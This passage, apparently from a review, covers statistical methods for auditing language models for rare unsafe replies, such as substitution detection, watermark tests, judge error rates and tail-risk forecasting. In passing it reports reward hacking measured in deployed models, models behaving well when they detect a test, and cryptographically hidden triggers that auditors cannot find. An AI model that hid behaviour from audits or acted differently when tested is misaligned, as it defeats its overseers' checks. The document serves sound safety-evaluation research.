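The best test of these ideas on whole replies comes from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which aims to detect services that secretly answer a share of requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* calculates how unlikely each reply's words are under the advertised model, compared with that model's typical output. It then counts the replies that score more than three standard deviations above the expected value.

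Honest services also differ in their sampling temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and these differences shift the scores of all replies together. Mei and colleagues removed most of this shift by fitting one temperature to each batch. They then set the threshold high enough for each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest services.

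With 200 requests and 10% of replies substituted, the count detected the main substitute in 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of audits in four settings. Two tests that compare whole samples, one based on ranks and one on average differences between texts, detected nothing in the two settings where Mei and colleagues tried them with the same set of legitimate configurations. But counts of extremes based on three cruder scores detected the substitute in at most 13% of audits, and without the fitted temperature the detection rate fell to zero in three of the four settings. One close substitute, an earlier version of the advertised model, was almost never detected in long replies, even at a share of 25% and with 400 requests.

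An auditor looking for unsafe replies has a similar problem, because safe models differ in tone and style. A difference in style shifts the average score, which can look like a small amount of misbehaviour in every reply. The style difference may have less effect on the number of extreme replies, provided the auditor first adjusts for the general shift.

Research on watermarks has tested the same mixture, with words in place of replies. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens (words or pieces of words). When a person edits the text, the pattern survives in only a share ε of the tokens. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tried a standard detector, which adds up a score for each token, on texts of 400 tokens at α = 1%. It detected 87.8% of unedited texts. It detected 64.7% after they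 replaced a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms, and only 30.2% after they replaced the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest signal. A small part of each text had apparently supplied much of the evidence.

Li and colleagues also prove that additive detectors like these fall short of the best possible detection boundary. In their model, the share of watermarked tokens is n^(−β) and the signal in each weakens as n^(−q). The best test works if q + 2β < 1, but sums work only if q + β < ½. With q = 0.2 and 10,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, the best test can detect shares down to about 2.5%, while sums can detect shares down to about 6.3%. A test that compares the whole distribution of p-values with the one expected by chance, leaving out the most extreme p-values for stability, reaches the best boundary without knowing ε. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark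 Detection* (2025) tried eight tests of this general type on three watermarks and found that they could match or beat existing detectors.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study a newer watermark. In one version of it, the simple sum does reach the best boundary. But if the share of surviving tokens stays fixed as the text grows, the sum's miss rate falls more slowly than the best possible rate. They propose a weighted scan of counts at many cut-offs, which achieves both the boundary and the best rate without needing the share to be known. The choice between a sum and a count therefore depends on the distribution of the scores as well as on ε.

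### When the share or the kind of unsafe reply is unknown

If the auditor can estimate r but doesn't know ε, a rough guess is often good enough. In the three-kinds example, suppose the auditor uses ε = 0.01 when the true share is 0.001. A blatant reply then outweighs 102 borderline ones instead of 460, but 102 is still far more than the chance variation of 9.5. With a guess of ε = 0.1, it outweighs only 18, and chance variation begins to matter.

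A safer method is to calculate the likelihood ratio of the whole set for several shares, such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, and average the results. With four shares, the average is at least a quarter of the ratio for the correct one, so the auditor loses at most a factor of four in evidence, which is small in a large audit. Choosing the share and shift that give the highest ratio is riskier because, as Donoho and Jin note, for normal scores this maximum grows without limit even when every reply is safe.

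If the auditor cannot estimate P1, higher criticism still works with p-values calculated from safe replies alone, as long as unsafe replies tend to score higher. By chance, the smallest p-value alone pushes the statistic above 5 for nearly 4% of safe models, so a false alarm rate of 1% would require a threshold of about 10. Donoho and Jin address this by ignoring p-values below 1/n, which helps when the evidence lies in moderately high scores. In the three-kinds example with 1,000 replies, however, this would discard the blatant reply, whose p-value is 0.0001. An auditor worried about missing a single blatant reply should also test the largest score.

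Walther found that the usual large-sample formula for the higher criticism threshold, meant to give a false alarm rate of 5%, gave a rate between 18% and 21%. A similar formula for the Berk–Jones statistic, which measures the excess at each cut-off by a likelihood ratio, gave 6% to 7%. Higher criticism did better when β was above about ¾, and Berk–Jones did better when β was lower. Walther therefore proposed averaging the likelihood ratios over the cut-offs, with half the weight on the smallest p-value. In the simulations, this average did about as well as the better of the two tests at each β. An auditor can find the threshold for any of these statistics by simulating many audits of safe models.

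A simpler option is to run several rules and divide the false alarm rate among them. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) recommends Fisher's sum for many weak effects and the Simes test for a few strong ones. The Simes test compares each ordered p-value with a limit that rises with its rank. In the example with normal scores, suppose the auditor allows a false alarm rate of a third of 1% for each of three rules, based on the average, the count above 2.4 and the largest score, and flags the model if any of them passes its threshold. The combined test detects at least 85%, 56% and 79% of unsafe models in the three cases. The best single rule for each case detects 92%, 74% and 86%, but the auditor would have to know in advance which one to use.

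All of these methods need many safe examples to produce accurate p-values for rare replies. With 1,000 reference replies, the smallest p-value an auditor can justify is about one in a thousand, so a reply that occurs once in 10,000 safe replies looks no more unusual than one that occurs once in 1,000. Any error in the reference set also affects all the p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that Fisher's method needs a stricter nominal level for this reason.

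The auditor's examples may also not include the kind of misbehaviour that occurs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* tested the equivalent case by leaving the substitute model out of the data used to build the audit. With 80 queries and 30% of replies coming from the substitute, the average detection rate fell only from 85% to 78% among pairs of models that the method could tell apart reasonably well. The test needed only replies that were unusual for the advertised model, whatever their source. It would still miss an unsafe reply that the scorer rates as ordinary.

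Once an audit has flagged a model, the count also gives an estimate of ε. If a share f of all replies passes the cut-off, the same study estimates

ε ≈ (f − a) / (q − a),

with a and q as before. Suppose classifier A marks 1.1% of a model's replies. Its rates of 0.1% and 50.1% then give an unsafe share of 2%. If the auditor doesn't know how often the classifier catches this kind of unsafe reply, setting q to 1 gives a cautious estimate of 1%.

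## What a run with no unsafe reply shows

The simplest counting rule flags a model if even one of its n replies is unsafe. It suits misbehaviour that safe models never show, because a single unsafe reply then settles the question. An unsafe model passes only when all n of its replies happen to be safe. For independent replies with an unsafe share of ε this has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so

detection rate = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

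The table gives the number of queries needed for three detection rates.

| Unsafe share | 50% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Real misbehaviour can fall in the lower rows. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. They found "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model), in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. At that rate, an auditor would need about 8,500 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Before the release, they had forecast a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000, at which the auditor would need about 176,000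 replies.

The rule also produces false alarms if safe models sometimes give unsafe replies. With 2,995 queries, it flags 95% of models that give unsafe replies 0.1% of the time, but also 78% of models that do so half as often.

### An upper limit on the unsafe share

After a clean run, the auditor can turn the formula around and ask which unsafe shares would make the result surprising. The 95% upper limit is the share at which only 5% of audits would come out clean:

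1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article in a medical journal. For AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, a run with no unsafe reply gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of unsafe replies, or 5,700 per million.

The probability that the model is safe also depends on what the auditor believed before the test, so it can't be calculated from the limit alone. Suppose one model in ten gives unsafe replies 0.1% of the time and the others never do. A clean run of 520 replies lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 6.2%, and a clean run of 2,995 lowers it to 0.6%.

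Calculating the limit requires only the number of unsafe replies and the number of independent tries. Developers have often left these numbers out. In a preliminary review of nine documents on frontier models, the newest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both numbers exactly for a rate of harmful behaviour. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on exactly four of 328 prompts, which is enough to calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts.

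### How far a clean run moves the odds

The safer hypothesis is often that a model misbehaves less, not that it never does. Kaur compares an unsafe share of ε with half that share, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then

Λ = [(1 − ε) / (1 − ε/2)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−nε/2).

With 520 prompts and ε = 0.001, this ratio is 0.77. An auditor who thought the model had a 10% chance of having the higher share would lower that to 7.9% after a clean run, so the run is almost no evidence. If the safer model never gave unsafe replies, the ratio would be 0.59. The safer model's occasional unsafe replies therefore remove about half of the evidence, measured on a log scale.

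The next table gives the number of clean replies that would divide the odds of the higher share by 2, 10 or 100.

| Higher share | By 2 | By 10 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for harms at the 1% level but far too small for rare ones. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean run cannot even halve the odds for shares below about 0.0014%. That limit is an assumption, and it looks low for a large developer, since Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

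Exactly one unsafe reply among n multiplies the odds by nearly 2Λ, because the worse model is twice as likely to give an unsafe reply and slightly less likely to give each safe one. For 520 replies, the likelihood ratios are as follows.

| Higher share | Unsafe replies expected at that share | Clean run | One unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
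| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean run is stronger evidence than one unsafe reply only when ε exceeds about ln 2/n, which is 0.13% for 520 replies. At that threshold, a model with the higher share would give 0.69 unsafe replies on average. At twice the threshold, one unsafe reply is no evidence either way. Above that, it favours the safer hypothesis, because the worse model should have given more. Kaur correctly notes that at a share of 1% the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one unsafe reply, but at that share both results favour the safer hypothesis.

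All of this concerns how often a model misbehaves, not whether it can produce a certain harmful output at all. One reproducible example is almost conclusive evidence that it can, but a run with no unsafe reply is very weak evidence that it can't.

### One discriminating attempt against thousands of weak ones

A single failed attempt to elicit harm can be as strong evidence of safety as thousands of clean replies (see the background section). Let h₁ be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model and h₀ the probability that it does so from a safe one. A failure to elicit harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − h₁)/(1 − h₀), and a success multiplies them by h₁/h₀.

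| h₁ | h₀ | Factor after a failure | Factor after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.9995 | 2 |

Kaur measures evidence in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor. One failure in the first row gives 3.17 bits, and one clean reply in the last row gives 0.00072. Dividing the first number by the second gives the earlier figure of about 4,400 clean replies.

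An attack success rate measures only h₁, which is 90% in each of the first three rows, so readers can't tell from it what a failure means.

In the fourth row, a success nearly proves that the model is unsafe, but a failure only halves the odds that it is. A failure is reassuring only if the procedure seldom fails on unsafe models.

Measuring h₁ takes a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their procedure works on them. Measuring h₀ is harder still, since it requires a model known to be acceptable. If h₀ is uncertain, the auditor can use the highest plausible value, which understates the evidence. A control can also mislead: a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test has a lower h₁ than the control, so its failures to misbehave are worth less than the formula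 gives. (An attack that adapts to earlier replies counts as one attempt, however many prompts it uses.)

### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge makes no errors. False flags harm the test far more than missed unsafe replies do. If the judge misses one unsafe reply in ten but never flags a safe one, a 95% detection rate at ε = 0.1% takes only slightly more queries, 3,328 instead of 2,995.

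Take a judge that catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. After 299 replies, it has flagged at least one reply from 95% of perfectly safe models, so flagging a model on any hit is hopeless. The auditor has to count flags and compare the count with what a safe model would produce. A safe model's replies get flags 1% of the time. If ε = 0.1%, an unsafe model's replies get them

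0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.089%

of the time, and only about one flag in twelve is genuine.

According to the efficacy formula from the previous section, the test needs about 77,000 replies to reach a detection rate of 80% at a false alarm rate of 5%. With that many replies, the judge flags about 770 if the model is safe and 839 if it is unsafe, with a standard deviation of about 28. The formula ignores the slightly larger variation in the unsafe model's count, and including it raises the number of replies needed to about 80,000.

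The auditor must also know the false-flag rate precisely. If the judge flags 1.1% of safe replies instead of the assumed 1%, a perfectly safe model looks slightly worse than the unsafe one. The same problem affects measurements of real use. A grader that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would add ten flags per 100,000, six times the rate that Williams and colleagues forecast for calculator hacking.

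Having a person or a stronger model recheck every flagged reply takes much less effort than sending more queries. Suppose this recheck confirms all the genuine flags and removes some of the false ones.

| False flags removed | Replies needed | Rechecks for a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | – |
| 90% | 10,700 | 107 |
| 99% | 3,000 | 30 |
| All | 1,800 | 18 |

About a hundred rechecks can replace nearly 70,000 queries. The auditor flags the model after two confirmed replies if rechecking removes 99% of the false flags, and after one if it removes them all.

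The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If the second judge also wrongly flags half of the safe replies that the first wrongly flags, the audit still needs about 41,000 replies. Asking the same model again with the same instructions may therefore help little. Graded scores can also help, since they let the auditor give more weight to a clearly unsafe reply than to a doubtful one.

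### Inputs that are rare in the audit and common in use

A run with no unsafe reply puts an upper limit on the share of unsafe replies only for the kind of queries the auditor sent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests hardly ever include snow. Almost every trip by a driver in a snowy region then falls outside what the tests covered. Similarly, a language model may receive few toxic messages in an evaluation but many from some of its users.

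Let ε be the share of audit queries that trigger the bad behaviour and δ the share of triggering inputs in use. Let L be the difference in average loss between triggering inputs and others, with losses running from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that any method of estimating the average loss in use from n randomly drawn audit queries has, for a safe or an unsafe model, an expected error of at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ⁿ.

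The reason is simple. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, no query triggers the behaviour, and the safe and unsafe models then give the same replies. The auditor has to make the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by at least δL, so the errors for the two models average at least δL/2. (This argument gives a bound twice as large as Srivastava's, which comes from a less direct proof.)

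Suppose one test drive in 10,000 has snow, the car fails whenever it snows, and a customer drives only in snow. After 1,000 test drives, the bound on the error is 23 percentage points. Reducing the bound to about one percentage point takes 30,000 drives.

Could a clever auditor do better by choosing each query in the light of earlier replies? Srivastava constructs models whose triggers are scattered over the possible inputs as if at random, so that every query, however chosen, hits one with probability ε. The expected error is then at least

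(εL/4) · (1 − nε).

This number is much smaller because triggers scattered this way are on average no more common in use than in the audit. With ε = 0.0001, L = 1 and 1,000 queries, it is about 0.002 percentage points. Srivastava needs cryptography to make triggers common in use but practically impossible for an adaptive auditor to find. The behaviour then appears only when an input contains the solution to a puzzle that the auditor cannot solve.

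These are worst cases, and Srivastava does not argue that ordinary trained models behave like this. Nothing prevents a tester who thinks of snow from testing for it. The passive bound is the more useful of the two in practice because it shows the risk of sampling from a convenient collection of prompts. Such collections can be unlike real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 messages from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the messages. That comparison covers only ordinary users, and the benchmarks may well be closer to what attackers send.

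One remedy is to draw the audit queries from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model answer instead. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for calculator hacking, and they attribute most of it to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Old conversations were evidently a good guide to new ones here, though they cannot include uses people have yet to invent.

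### Forecasting from the probability of each query

A run with no unsafe reply shows only that each query produced a safe reply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each query's *elicitation probability* p, the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour. Of two queries that have produced only refusals, one may have an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion, and the auditor would like to know which query is which.

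Small probabilities add up. If a model receives 100,000 queries and each has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. In general, this aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high p, and the worst of these may be too rare for the evaluation set to contain. To forecast them, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is nearly a straight line for high scores:

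log(share above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

The parameters a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of log p shrinks by a third from the first threshold to the second, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast elicitation probability is then 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million.

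Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all evaluation and deployment sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a run with no unsafe reply does not by itself give such a forecast.

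Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. In all the experiments, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation sets.

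Sampling enough replies to measure small probabilities is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample k replies from the altered model, and correct for the change:

p ≈ (1/k) · sum over the harmful replies of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model).

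With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also found that a model that gives one safe reply to a request may still give a harmful one when sampled many times. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% at least once when each request was randomly sampled 10,000 times. Some of these hits may be judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would produce a hit for 63% of requests even if every reply were safe. But the same judge flagged replies to only 18% of requests with Olmo-3-7B, so its false-flag rate on that model's replies was probably much lower than one in 10,000.

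The probability of a harmful answer also depends on how the question is worded. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised that chance to 28%.

Two later tests of forecasting gave different results. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests and accurately predicted the worst elicitation probabilities in the other 70%. This was an easy test because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same requests in both.

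Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the straight-line method to real user messages marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246 at each model's worst deployment size. Each forecast used 44 messages, fewer than in any of the original tests. With 5,000 messages and a similar score, the forecast for one small model was slightly too high on average.

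Schwarzer and Niekum show that forecasts can be large underestimates when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input. The line may fit the common kinds well, but it describes only those. In a game they built, the model had to keep a password secret, and optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains no such attack 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one 94% of the time. The any-hit formula therefore applies to these forecasts too. A kind of query with share ε can influence the line only if it appears in the evaluation set of n queries, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

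An auditor can also search for rare, severe replies instead of extrapolating to them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the most severe replies, generate variations whose replies are at least as severe, and repeat. Each round estimates the probability of reaching the next level of severity from the last, and multiplying these estimates gives the overall probability. If each is 10%, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. Unlike ordinary red teaming, which finds failures without measuring how common they are, this method estimates their probability, in some cases from as few as 200 replies. Eshra and colleagues tested it on excessively long and repetitive replies, whose severity is easy to grade. Their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, so they use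 the results to compare models, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

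## How errors in the per-reply score grow with the number of replies

An auditor who assumes a slightly wrong false-flag rate can mistake a safe model for an unsafe one, and this becomes more likely with more replies. The same problem affects learned log-likelihood ratios. Suppose a classifier scores safe replies too high by b on average, and one reply's score has standard deviation σ. Over n replies the errors add up to nb, while the standard deviation of the summed score grows only as σ√n. The total error is b√n/σ of these standard deviations, which exceeds one when n is greater than (σ/b)².

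With b = 0.02 and σ = 0.4, this happens at 400 replies. The table shows what happens to a safe model when the auditor sets the threshold for α = 1% without knowing about b.

| Replies | Total error | Chance variation | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 400 | 8 | 8 | 9.2% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 16 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 99.6% |

After 400 replies, the error in the summed score S reaches 8. This multiplies the estimated odds that the model is unsafe by e⁸, or about 3,000, so exp(S) is useless as a measure of evidence.

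How much this error matters depends on its size relative to the signal, which also grows in proportion to n. If the exact log-likelihood ratios are normal with σ = 0.4, they average −0.08 for a safe model and +0.08 for an unsafe one. That gap of 0.16 is eight times the error of 0.02, so more replies still separate the two models and only the threshold needs correcting. The gap is much smaller when misbehaviour is rare. If 1% of an unsafe model's replies are unsafe and those replies score 1 higher on average, the gap is 0.01, which is half the error, and adding more queries cannot make up for it.

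Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't help. The error in the average stays at b while chance variation shrinks to σ/√n, so their ratio is the same as for the sum. The levelling-off that Touron and colleagues found for a rescaled sum therefore wouldn't protect a test on its own.

### Where the average error comes from

If errors varied at random from reply to reply, they would mostly cancel, and their total would grow only as √n for n replies. But a trained classifier makes the same error every time it scores the same reply, and its errors rarely average exactly zero, so the total can grow faster. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of likelihood ratios for long sequences, points out that taking logarithms does not guarantee that the total error will grow only as √n. It also notes that a method combining neural ratios for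 single steps became less accurate on long sequences.

A simple calculation suggests how large b may be. An auditor who estimates the average score of safe replies from N of them will be wrong by about σ/√N. With σ = 0.4 and N = 400, that is 0.02, the value in the example. In general, this error reaches one standard deviation when the audit has as many replies as the reference set. If the auditor allows for it, 1,000 audit replies compared with 250 reference replies are worth only

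1/(1/1,000 + 1/250) = 200

replies compared with an exactly known average. However many queries the auditor sends, they are never worth more than 250.

Training on whole data sets has a similar problem. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, trained networks on simulated data sets to estimate the number of tiny particles that weaken a block of steel. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 80% of the time contained it 97% of the time, because they were much too wide. With about 32,000 simulations, they contained it 84% of the time. Frazier and colleagues conclude that the number of simulations must grow faster than the number of observations.

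The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) tried to control these errors in a realistic analysis, *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, which multiplied neural likelihood ratios over simulated collisions to measure properties of the Higgs boson. The collaboration trained many networks on resampled versions of the training data and averaged their outputs. Averaging reduces the part of b that comes from chance in training, and the spread between the networks shows roughly how large that part is. Averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share, so the collaboration also recommends testing the complete statistic on simulated data sets.

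The likelihood ratio must average 1 over safe replies, by definition, so averaging the estimated ratios over safe replies can reveal errors in them. If every estimate is 2% too high, the expected average is 1.02. But if the log-likelihood ratios are normal with standard deviation σ = 0.4, an average over 400 replies has a standard error of about 0.02, so this check would often miss the error.

Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles*, estimate a density ratio by combining several trained functions with fitted weights. They then carry the uncertainty in the weights through to any quantity estimated from the ratio. They used the method to estimate the share of one kind of particle jet in a mixed sample, which is mathematically like estimating the unsafe share ε, and their error ranges were about as reliable as intended.

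### Errors that a new threshold removes

If b is the same for every model, the auditor doesn't need to know it, provided the threshold comes from known safe models that answered the same number of queries. The sums and the threshold then shift by the same amount, as they would with an uncorrected class imbalance in training.

Errors that depend on the topic are more troublesome. Suppose a classifier scores replies about programming 0.05 too high and replies about medicine 0.05 too low. If the auditor sets the threshold with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. If 70% of the replies in the next audit are about programming, the average error is

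0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.02,

which is enough to produce the false alarms in the table. Asking every model the same questions prevents this. If the questions have to change, the auditor can subtract from each score the average that safe models get on that question or topic.

Neither method removes an error that is particular to one model, such as a classifier's bias against its style. Comparing the model with an earlier version of itself may help. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same AI judge to rate a model before and after further training. Biases that affect both ratings equally cancel, but the comparison will still miss a change that the judge cannot recognise. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. An auditor can run this test on the whole procedure before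 trusting it, but it would not reveal a bias against one model, because that bias would affect both samples.

The threshold also has to be set in the same reasoning mode as the test, because a threshold set in the other mode may be wrong. Kaplan trained a reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

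A control model can expose an error that would otherwise look like a signal. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma trained a small model further on text that included the answers to some test questions. The model's results on those questions then differed from its results on unseen questions by 0.19 standard deviations. A matching model trained without the answers showed the same gap. When the training text included the full questions and answers, the gap was about one standard deviation larger than in the matching model, so that signal was real.

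### Setting the threshold on whole audits

The auditor can use the summed score without assuming that its size is correct. To do this, the auditor runs the complete audit on each of K known safe models, with the same queries, settings and n, and computes a sum for each. The simplest rule flags a new model if its sum is higher than all K of these. If the new model is safe and comparable to the others, its sum is equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1 sums, so the false alarm rate is 1/(K + 1). A rate of 5% requires 19 safe models, and a rate of 1% requires 99.

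With fewer models, the auditor has to assume something about the shape of the distribution of safe models' sums. If it is roughly normal, 20 safe models give a 1% threshold about 2.6 of their standard deviations above their mean, compared with 2.33 if the true mean and standard deviation were known.

Each calibration example must be a whole audit of one model. If the auditor instead mixed replies from all the safe models and drew artificial sets from the mixture, differences between the models would average out, and the threshold would be too low.

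A poor classifier then reduces detections but does not cause extra false alarms. *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (2020) proves this for tests built from a classifier's estimated odds. These tests remain valid even if the odds are badly wrong, provided the thresholds are well estimated. As the classifier improves, the detection rate approaches that of the exact likelihood ratio test. When "safe" covers several possibilities, the method finds a threshold for each and uses the strictest. *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (2021) extends the approach to averages of the multiplied odds over many possible parameter values, again estimating the thresholds separately.

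The ATLAS Collaboration makes the same distinction. A badly trained classifier makes an analysis less sensitive if physicists use it only to sort events into bins and take each bin's frequency from simulation, but it can bias the result if they use its output directly as a likelihood ratio. Calibration is easier for physicists, who can simulate as many data sets as the threshold requires, than for auditors, who may have only a few dozen models known to be safe.

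### Tests that need no correct ratio

A permutation test needs no set of safe models, only reference replies that should look like the audited model's replies if that model is safe. The auditor scores both groups and records the difference between their average scores. The next step is to shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the difference. With 199 shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with a difference at least as large) / 200.

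If the model is safe and its replies are interchangeable with the reference replies, any error in the classifier affects both groups alike. The test is then valid for any score fixed in advance, even one unrelated to likelihood ratios. It also remains valid with a small reference set, because the shuffles reproduce the chance variation in both groups.

A set classifier can be safer when single replies carry too little information for a network to learn their ratios accurately, as in the Higgs boson experiment of Azaklı and Stelzer. An auditor can get part of its benefit more simply by training a logistic regression on whole audits, with S as its only input. At a fixed n, the intercept can correct for the total error nb, and the slope can shrink sums that are too extreme. The regression needs labelled audits from a fair number of safe and unsafe models, and a strict false alarm rate still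 requires a calibrated threshold.

### Planning an audit from calibration data

Shihab and colleagues tested how well an auditor can predict a permutation test's detection rate. The test was meant to detect whether a model had seen some share ε of a set of texts in training. They divided their labelled texts into three parts and used one to choose or train the score, another to measure how well it separated seen from unseen texts, and the last for the audit itself. An auditor who used the same texts for all three steps would choose a score partly because it happened to do well on those texts, and would then overestimate how well it would perform.

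Shihab and colleagues' first experiment covered six combinations of three models and two text collections. They estimated the score's efficacy e from the calibration texts and used it to predict the detection rate for many values of ε and n. Across the six combinations, the predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in the measured rates. The predictions were less accurate when the detection rate was between 20% and 90%, the range that matters most, with average errors of 6 to 25 percentage points.

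However, all six combinations failed a validity check. The seen and unseen texts came from different sources, so a classifier that read only the texts could tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can predict detection rates, but not that the score detected memory of the training data.

A later experiment avoided this problem by splitting each text collection at random and training the models further on one half. Nine of its twelve combinations passed the checks. For each of these, Shihab and colleagues used the simple efficacy formula to calculate how many texts the audit would need to detect ε = 20% with a detection rate of 80% at α = 5%. At these rates the formula is

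n ≈ (2.49/(εe))²,

with a small increase for the limited reference set. It failed in all nine.

The alternative was to simulate the test. The program drew scores at random from the calibration data, ran the permutation test on them, and repeated this with increasing n until the detection rate was reliably above 80%. It then confirmed this n on calibration data it had set aside.

| | Simple formula | Simulated test |
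|---|---|---|
| Texts prescribed | 14 to 72 | 30 to 120 |
| Compared with the number needed (median) | 59% | 136% |
| Measured detection rate | 1% to 74% | 79% to 92% |

The simulation gave a number for eight of the nine combinations. It gave none for the ninth because the detection rate it predicted was never high enough. The formula gave 22 texts for that combination, and the test detected almost nothing.

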